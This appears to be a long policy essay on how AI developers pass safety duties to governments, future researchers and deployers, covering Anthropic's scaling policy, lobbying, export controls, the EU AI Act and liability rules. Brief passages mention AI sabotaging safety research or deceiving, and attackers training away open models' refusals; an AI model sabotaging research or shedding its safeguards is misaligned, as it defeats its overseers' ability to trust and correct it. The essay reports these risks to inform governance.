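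In the Pentagon's case, a duty limited to the model itself would require Anthropic to test how reliably Claude identifies targets and report the results honestly, but would not determine whether the military may go ahead despite poor results. Anthropic could still refuse to supply Claude for that purpose, and the two sides were closer on this than the lawsuits suggest. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that criticised the California decision, Thayer (2026) objected to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", but accepted that a company may decline the government's business.

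## The case for relying on governments and later research

Some safety work doesn't belong to anyone in the supply chain. A hospital can check the doses a model suggests, but it cannot slow a race between developers to build AI that improves itself. And no developer or deployer can keep such AI under control if nobody yet knows how. Developers often leave these problems to governments and future researchers. Unlike a customer who signs a contract, neither group has agreed to do the work, so a developer can easily assign them a task they will never do.

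### Why a careful company might not stop

Suppose the most careful developer halts work because it cannot show that its next model is safe. Its customers can switch to a rival, and investors and researchers may follow. The rival builds a similar model a few months later with weaker safeguards, while the company that stopped has no leading model to study and less influence over the law. A government could avoid this by making every developer in its jurisdiction stop at once. It can also demand test results that companies would not share with one another.

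Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the competition a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Governments also have a better claim to decide how much risk to accept, because voters can remove legislators who accept too much on their behalf. Most of the people who would live through an AI catastrophe, or benefit from a cure that AI discovered, have no say in what any AI company does and cannot vote out executives such as Sam Altman or Dario Amodei.

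### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic built this argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*.

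Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the new approach of separating what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for every frontier developer. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

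| What AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and testing for jailbreaks | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
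| Commit sabotage while doing sensitive work | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, and publish reports that an outsider has reviewed | A strong argument that state-backed teams and the company's own staff could not use the model to cause catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one itself |

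Anthropic mostly promises to carry out activities itself and recommends results for the industry to achieve. It expects to achieve the results in the first two rows but will not guarantee them. It writes of the recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would like "third parties" to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. National regulators could eventually do this, and auditors and standards bodies could do it voluntarily in the meantime.

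Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety, in which case Anthropic would match or exceed their precautions before going ahead.

These promises cover models past the threshold in the table's last row, the automation of AI research. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met that threshold, based on the progress it expects rather than on what current models have done. The promises therefore matter now, but they don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves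 the decision to the company.

The policy places some checks on that decision. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's AI poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by citing its rivals, it must publish an analysis of those rivals and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, although NPR reports that the founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust.

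The argument about competition also depends on whether a pause would increase the risk from other developers by more than the risk that Anthropic's next model would have posed. Only then would the pause make the world less safe, and the policy does not quantify this comparison. The risk could increase that much if Anthropic's customers and researchers moved to a reckless company, but a pause might also give rivals less reason to hurry. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

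The argument is even weaker for everyday harms, which a company can usually correct without falling behind in a race. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harms such as ordinary chatbot errors.

### The Center for AI Safety's criticism

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI after warning about the danger, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed. The signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and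 Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the Center cites the February change to the policy. It seems fair to say the policy was "weakened", since a commitment to pause became a commitment to pause in certain circumstances, but "quietly" is less fair because Anthropic published the new text with its reasons and keeps a public list of revisions.

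Amodei came closest to replying for Anthropic at the stock exchange the next day, though he did not present his remarks as an answer to the statement. NPR quotes him promising to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Taken literally, this promise goes further than the policy, because it has no exception for a race against careless rivals. But Amodei did not say how much confidence would be enough or who would judge.

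Amodei had defended the policy change more fully in October, in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and summarises the exchange. Amodei thought Anthropic needed the flexibility. He also described a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry and has far more influence if it is at the frontier. As evidence of sincerity, he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards.

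Nate Soares, who signed the statement, accepts that the right choice may be unclear for a company that believes it can build dangerous technology more safely than its competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that such a company has an even greater responsibility to do everything it can to "change the circumstances". By that standard, a developer that says only governments can solve the problem should press them hard to do so.

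In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes a July letter requesting government help with tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development, and presents it as a sign that other labs increasingly share Anthropic's concern.

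### What developers ask for and what they lobby against

A developer gives up little by calling for regulation until a legislature is considering a particular rule. In the best-known example, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper in September 2022, while the EU was deciding how its AI Act should treat general-purpose models, arguing that its models should not be treated as inherently high-risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it acknowledged that customers might use the model in high-risk ways. Billy Perrigo revealed the paper in June 2023 in his TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

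OpenAI's context argument would have left the heaviest duties with deployers. A month before Perrigo's article, Altman had urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The two positions are compatible, since GPT-3 was weak by the standards Altman had in mind. But OpenAI resisted a rule that might soon have covered its existing products while asking for one that did not yet exist.

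A federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz considered it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin said it seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a company from developing or deploying AI.

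If Calvin read the bill correctly, the bill fits badly with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wants outsiders to decide whether a developer has made an adequate case for safety, but their decision would have little force if the government could hardly ever act when they found the case inadequate. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want limits on that power, because the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. A single national rule would also be simpler to follow than many state rules. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

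Amodei also cited SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically risky. This advocacy is better evidence of sincerity than a general call for oversight, because the law would bind Anthropic itself.

### What governments can do once weights are public

Governments may also act too late, because their power over a model depends heavily on whether one company still holds its weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, *How Export Controls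 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled access to the models. The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download the model and run it on its own hardware. Lawfare called the release the market's reply.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that many users depend on and few organisations control. Publication is one, because a government can require tests or a licence before a developer uploads the weights. After publication, it can still restrict the advanced chips needed to run the largest models quickly, or set rules for companies that host models for others. These measures would make large-scale misuse harder, but would do little to stop someone from misusing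 a small model on a laptop.

American policymakers have recognised the difficulty before. A January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, would have controlled the weights of some very large models but exempted public ones, as the policy researcher Lennart Heim explained on a Lawfare podcast. An article in Just Security predicted that export controls on open-source models would be "porous and ineffective". It recommended deciding how to release each model based on an assessment of its risk.

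A developer that publishes weights and then calls on governments to deal with the consequences has already removed their most effective option.

### Leaving it to better methods

Some appeals to later research are only a line about "future work" in an impact statement, but the serious version is a plan to use AI for safety research. Current methods cannot guarantee that a model much more capable than people will do what people want. But AI can do safety research, and Mowshowitz's article includes a figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. If developers can build a model that is as good as a human safety researcher, and can trust it, they can run many copies to work out how to make the next model safe. That model can then help with the one after it, so safety research would speed up along with AI.

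OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. Its superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

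The idea itself has held up better. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. They had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures of small open models without making the models much less capable. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks.

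The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in audits over longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to develop methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents with the humans' ideas did not help. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, who had at most eight hours and could not refine their methods against the results before submitting them.

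Public benchmarks could already measure all ten failures. An agent working on sycophancy can try a method, look at the score and try again. Much of safety research has no such score, so a researcher has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing before anyone knows the result.

AI models seem much worse at judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had apparently not improved at this task, though they had improved greatly at many others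 in those months.

*SoundnessBench* (2026), which compared models' verdicts on machine-learning proposals with those of experts, shows how a model can go wrong as a reviewer. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt raised that rejection rate to 55.6%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

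Poor judgement matters more when AI both does the research and helps to check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets out three ways the plan could fail. A model could sabotage the research. People and AI might find no solution, though they would at least know that they had failed. The paper concentrates on the third, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model, believing they had made it safe.

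The evidence so far supports using AI to research problems that people can already measure. It gives developers much less reason to build a model they can't yet control on the assumption that AI will have worked out how to control it by the time it is finished.

### What would make these appeals delegation

The usual test for delegation is whether there is a specific task, a recipient able to do it and a way to check the work. Governments and future researchers also need a deadline and money, because no contract obliges them to start. And the developer has to say what it will do if the work isn't finished.

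| Appeal | Who does the work | Deadline | Funds | If the work isn't done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for outside governance | Unnamed third parties | None | None specified | Anthropic decides, sometimes with extra approval |
| OpenAI's superalignment plan | A team inside OpenAI | July 2027 | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | Not stated |
| A request to government that would pass | An agency named in a bill | A date for its first decisions | A fee on large developers | The developer keeps models above a stated capability off the market |
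| A research plan that would pass | A named team with outside reviewers | Before training of a specified model begins | A budget that outsiders can audit | Training does not begin |

OpenAI's plan came surprisingly close, with a team, a deadline and a generous budget. But OpenAI had not promised to change course if the team failed, so it could close the team and keep building more capable models. A developer that had made its next model conditional on the team's results would have had a strong reason to give the team the computing power.

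Anthropic would object that the last column asks for the kind of unilateral promise it has given up. That is a good objection to an indefinite pause, but a developer can make a smaller promise, such as limiting a model to vetted customers until an outside reviewer accepts its safety case. It can also make the promise conditional on its rivals' actions, as Anthropic already does. Anthropic now judges for itself whether those conditions hold. If an independent body judged this instead, rivals would know what they had to do to trigger the promise, and Anthropic could not avoid it by deciding that the evidence was too weak.

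## The case for dividing duties by role

Each view so far gives most of the work to one party, including tasks that party cannot do. In the invented example of the children's hospital, the developer could not see the patients' records and the hospital could not retrain the model. An alternative is to give each party the duties it is equipped to carry out. Slater wanted duties to depend on knowledge and control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds a party's contribution to the risk and its capacity to prevent harm.

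In the hospital example, dividing duties by role produces two duties, whereas Calabresi's rule produced one. The developer trained the model and could find out by testing that the model assumes an adult patient, so the developer should warn its customers. The hospital has the records, so it should add each child's weight. The hospital can't fix a problem it hasn't heard of, and the warning does little unless the hospital acts on it.

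The idea appeals to companies as well as academics. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Salesforce, has long asked legislators for separate duties for developers and deployers, which would spare its members from answering for much of what their customers do. Microsoft also funded the research by Reed and colleagues, who think an organisation such as a bank that uses AI in a regulated activity should remain primarily responsible. That would benefit Microsoft as a company that sells AI to banks, but the researchers also recommend extending regulation to the bank's suppliers, which would be less favourable to Microsoft.

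The four measures can conflict. The developer of an open-weight model contributes a lot to the risk and knows a lot about it, but controls nothing after release. Measuring responsibility by knowledge also rewards ignorance. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that barely monitors its AI can plausibly claim it didn't know about a problem, while a company that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself. The measure therefore has to include what a party ought to have found out. Otherwise a developer that never tested its model on questions about children would owe the hospital less than one that did.

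### Who owes what under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to turn this principle into law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The Act uses "provider" both for a company that develops a general-purpose model and for one that makes a finished AI system. This section calls the first a developer and the second a system provider. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Intercom is the system provider of Fin, and the retailer is the deployer.

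Fin is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Intercom and the retailer owe little under the Act beyond telling shoppers they are dealing with AI and helping their staff understand it. Recruitment is on the list, and a software company might use a general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, which a supermarket chain then uses to hire people.

| Party | In the example | Main duties | Apply from |
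|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | An AI lab | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | The same lab, if its model is among the most advanced | All of the above, plus testing the model, reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft | August 2025 |
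| System provider | The software company | Manage the tool's risks, check its data, make human oversight possible, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it | December 2027 |
| Deployer | The supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep logs, and stop using it if it appears to pose a risk | December 2027 |

The Omnibus postponed the last two sets of duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), recruitment tools and other listed systems already on the market before December 2027 will generally be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The Omnibus did not postpone developers' duties, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before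 August 2025 comply. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

The lab must give the software company a description of the model's intended tasks and its acceptable use policy, technical specifications, instructions for building it into a product, and information about the data used to train and test it. It must offer this without being asked and keep it up to date. If the lab breaks the rules, the software company can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers. This is a sensible check because the company trying to use the documentation is likely to notice what is missing.

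The documentation is still generic. Reed and colleagues note that a developer has to record known risks of bias in its training data, but not how those risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Asking for more would be unreasonable. The lab can describe where its data came from, and the software company can then test whether the tool marks down older applicants.

The supermarket has the most limited duties, which mostly require it to take care. It must have a monitoring system but need not guarantee that nobody will be harmed. Its duty to stop using the tool is stricter. If the supermarket has reason to think the tool may be treating applicants unfairly enough to threaten their rights, it can't keep using the tool while it waits for a new version.

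The Act does well on the parts of the delegation test that concern a specific task and a named recipient, but its checks are weaker. Reed and colleagues worry that a regulator can confirm that a company has done the tests and paperwork without judging whether they made anyone safer. For most recruitment tools, the system provider itself carries out the assessment before sale.

### When a duty changes hands

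A company can take on a system provider's duties without building anything. Under *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu predates the Omnibus, but the Omnibus did not change these triggers. If the supermarket used an ordinary office assistant to rank applicants, it would become the system provider.

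The assistant's original maker would then no longer have that role for the supermarket's version, but would have to help. The European Parliament and Council said this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a warning about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. This is close to what McDermid and colleagues wanted upstream companies to pass on.

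The maker can avoid all of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. AI Now objected to this kind of disclaimer in 2023. This one has a reasonable defence, since a company that sells an office assistant shouldn't have to open its files to every customer that ignores the instructions. But the supermarket would still be ranking applicants with a system it did not understand. The exemption would be easier to justify if the maker also had to take reasonable steps to block the use it had ruled out.

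A separate rule requires the software company and the lab, as its supplier, to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the lab will provide. The Omnibus added AI models by name to the list of supplied components that need such an agreement. Publicly available open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), DLA Piper expects contracts to cover matters such as testing, model updates, audit rights and support after an incident. It gives the example of an insurance tool that one company built on another's model and a third company customised. Different companies may be responsible for explaining the model and controlling its updates, so the insurer needs to know which company does each before something goes wrong.

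This rule may cause trouble for Amazon because it has no exception for a supplier that disclaims high-risk uses, as Amazon does in its licence for Ergo. On a plain reading, Amazon would have to agree terms with a company that built a recruitment tool on Ergo. A developer would probably struggle to do that with thousands of companies that had only downloaded its model, unless the licence could serve as the agreement.

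The AI Office was still writing guidelines on these responsibilities in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Schnurr, in *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act*, suggests that the office could also publish voluntary model contract terms. These would particularly help small companies, which can't easily negotiate with a large developer. The Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with the other rules for high-risk systems, so there is some time to work this out.

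Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer outside the EU can clearly exclude its model from the European market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company counts as the model's provider. It chose to bring the model to Europe, so it should bear some responsibility, but it would have to document training in which it had no part. In practice, the rule is probably most useful for discouraging companies from using such models.

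### What open models are exempt from

Under the Act, developers of some open models do not have to document them for regulators, provide separate documentation to downstream companies or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by open models' contribution to research and partly by how much their developers already disclose.

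To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights, its architecture and information about its use, including its capabilities and limitations. Downstream companies lose the right to documentation prepared for them, but they should still be able to find this basic information. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This fits the principle of dividing duties by role well, because the developer can't correct a model after releasing its weights.

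The licence must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Developers may add proportionate safety restrictions, but the European Commission says that limits based on the number of users, or separate commercial licences for particular uses, disqualify a model. Ergo would probably fail this test because large hosts need a separate contract, so Amazon would owe downstream companies the same documentation as the developer of a closed model does.

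### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act anticipates that companies will modify one another's models, but does not specify when a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

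For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of computing operations, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trains on. If the software company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of old job applications, it uses about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

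If the lab trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴, or 50,000 times what the software company used. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the software company would become a provider only if it trained the model on more than a third as much text as the lab had, which here means more than 5 trillion tokens.

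If the company doesn't know how much computing power the lab used and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. For an original model that carries systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes that risk. For other models, it is a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose.

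| What the fine-tuner knows about the 70-billion-parameter model | Threshold (operations) | Text needed to reach it | Multiple of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab trained it on 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion tokens | About 80,000 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion tokens | About 800 |

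As the last row shows, the threshold for this model would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², about 63 times lower, if the lab kept its training compute secret. A well-funded company might plausibly reach the lower threshold by training on 79 billion tokens, for example to teach the model a new language. It could then take on a developer's duties because the actual developer hadn't disclosed its training compute.

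Few fine-tuners will come near these thresholds. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A company whose modification qualifies has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carries systemic risk, though, the company also has to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

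The threshold's main weakness is that computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Teaching a model a new language takes far more training than weakening its refusals, but is much less worrying. Nothing suggests that attackers would need a third of the original compute to train away the refusals of a model such as gpt-oss. California's vetoed SB 1047, which set its threshold at $10 million of fine-tuning, had the same problem.

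The Commission could use the broader test to cover a small but dangerous modification, since the one-third figure is only indicative. This seems unlikely, because the Commission has publicly told fine-tuners that they become providers "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark.

The original developer therefore keeps more of the duty than it may seem. The Commission moves duties to those who fine-tune a model on a very large scale because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a big modification would change the systemic risk. The same reasoning suggests that the original developer should foresee the effects of small modifications. For an open-weight model with systemic risk, this means testing what the model can do without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

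Even if the software company stays below the threshold, it still has duties as a system provider. It has to manage the risks of the recruitment tool, including any that its fine-tuning introduced.

### A ban that requires safeguards

The Omnibus also added a ban, applicable from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban requires system providers to take preventive measures, although it doesn't word them as a separate duty. A company may not release a system intended for making such material. It also may not release one that would foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

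The European Parliament and Council list examples of measures, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material, so an advertising agency would not break it by using a badly protected image generator for ordinary posters.

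Narayanan and Kapoor hesitated over intimate images because a model cannot know who has consented. Under the Omnibus, if a provider intends its system to make such images, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The provider has to obtain the context that the model lacks, much as Anthropic does when it vets biologists.

The ban is harder to apply to open weights. It covers what a system can do without "significant technical modification", and it isn't clear whether removing a safeguard from a downloaded model would count as significant if someone had published instructions. The recitals, which help courts interpret the law, allow for this difficulty to some extent, since corrections have to be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, including as open source. A provider that can't recall its weights might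 be able to do little more than publish a better version.

### Who pays when a product is defective

The AI Act's duties are backed by fines, which do not compensate injured people. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

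Suppose a company sells a dosing app built on someone else's model, and the app recommends an adult dose that injures a child. The family can claim against the company as the app's manufacturer. It can also claim against the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a component, if the model was defective, made the app defective, and was included in the app with the developer's consent. If both are liable, the family can recover full compensation from either one, and the two companies must then settle how to share it.

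The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in instructions from the app's manufacturer. This again allocates responsibility by role, but the family does not have to work out each company's role before anyone pays. Contracts can't take this right away. A clause like Intercom's, which gives clients no warranty for the output, might affect how two companies divide the compensation but would not defeat the family's claim.

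Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. The directive has no equivalent of the AI Act's one-third threshold, so a fine-tuner could be liable for a modification far too small to make it a provider under that Act.

Volunteers who develop open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt from liability. If a company builds their software into a product, the company is liable for its defects. This seems right, since the company chose the component and earns money from it. Courts may have to decide how far the exemption protects a large company that gives away its model weights to attract customers to its paid services.

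The directive still leaves much of the responsibility with downstream parties. A hospital that uses the dosing app is not its manufacturer, so national law determines whether the hospital was negligent in relying on it. The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. The shopper who was misled about a kettle's guarantee therefore couldn't claim under it, and neither could a job applicant whose only complaint was discrimination.

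### California's narrower law

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, gives duties almost entirely to developers. Companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

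Catastrophic here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 puts no duties on deployers, and it covers a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuner uses that much computing power itself. Downstream companies benefit a little from the published reports, which must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The law leaves all other harms, including wrong doses and unfair hiring, to other laws.

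It also dropped SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause a disaster. A large developer now writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for departing from it. This gives the developer a stronger reason to keep its promises than it had when they were voluntary. But it can reduce its risk of punishment by promising less, because the law does not set a minimum level of safety for the framework to achieve.

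### Harms that fit nobody's role

The main objection to dividing duties is that some harms come only from the way the parts combine. Reed and colleagues warn that a failure may arise from choices made all along the supply chain, each reasonable on its own, so that nobody is fully to blame.

Suppose a bank automates its loan decisions with parts from three suppliers. The first part reads scanned documents and leaves the income field blank when a scan is illegible. The second scores applicants and treats a blank income field as zero. The manuals for both parts describe this behavior. The third part is an agent that sends out decisions immediately, as the bank requested. The bank then refuses loans to applicants whose scans were illegible, although each supplier delivered what it promised.

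The simplest solution is to make someone responsible for the combined system. Under the AI Act, whoever combines the parts into a high-risk system must assess the finished system, and could have found this fault by testing it with a few bad scans. They need the suppliers' cooperation to do this, which is why the written agreements matter. British financial regulation offers a precedent. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to make sure suppliers disclose developments that could affect the service and give the firm and its auditors access to relevant data. Suppliers responded by offering contract terms designed for financial companies.

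The Product Liability Directive can make several companies liable for the same physical injury, so the injured person does not have to work out which one contributed most. This gives the companies a reason to examine how their products interact. But liability still requires a defective product, and a court might find that each part was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

Agents make the problem harder because they may choose the parts themselves, calling on other AI systems and tools as they work, including ones that Reed and colleagues describe as untrustworthy. Nobody can test a combination in advance if it doesn't exist until the agent assembles it. Reed and colleagues conclude that an organisation should use technical means to limit what an agent can do, because reviewing its decisions isn't enough. A bank could restrict its agent to a short list of tools that the bank had tested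 together. The agent would be less useful, but the bank would again know what it was responsible for.

Some gaps lie between laws as well as between companies. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated whether the social network X did enough to protect its users from illegal AI-generated images. According to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom's powers covered people encountering the images on X, but not the creation of such images by the standalone version of the chatbot Grok. The EU's new ban directly covers the making of intimate images. Legislators can close gaps like this once they notice them, but by then people have already been harmed.

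Assigning responsibility for the combination to one company does not help when the harm comes from many companies at once. If several banks use agents built on similar models, the agents may all sell the same assets at the same time. The sales could cause a crash even if each bank had tested its own agent thoroughly. Reed and colleagues think such correlated behaviour could spread faster among AI agents than among people.

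Only someone who can see all the banks can look for such a problem, which suggests the job belongs to a public supervisor. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and regulators can then require it to take part in tests and incident exercises. A parliamentary committee has also recommended stress tests designed for AI. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have enough expertise to spot these risks, and suggest that the major AI providers might have to do the analysis. The providers may well be the only ones able to do it, but a supervisor would still need enough expertise to notice if a provider had played down a risk in its own model.

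## Do downstream parties get the information and terms they need?

Deployers can't do the safety work developers leave to them unless they know about the model's problems and the developer's rules. A children's hospital, for example, can correct for a model that assumes every patient is an adult only if someone tells the hospital about the problem. It also needs to know the developer's rules, such as whether it may use the model in medicine. Developers of open-weight models mostly provide this information in documents on a download page, but these often leave out what a deployer needs or get lost when someone alters the model. Developers of closed models can make customers accept a contract before using the model, so customers are more likely to see their rules, but many of these developers publish little about the model itself.

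### What 500 model cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards, acceptable use policies and licences of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets people use, change and redistribute a model with very few conditions.

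| What the model came with | Models (of 500) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
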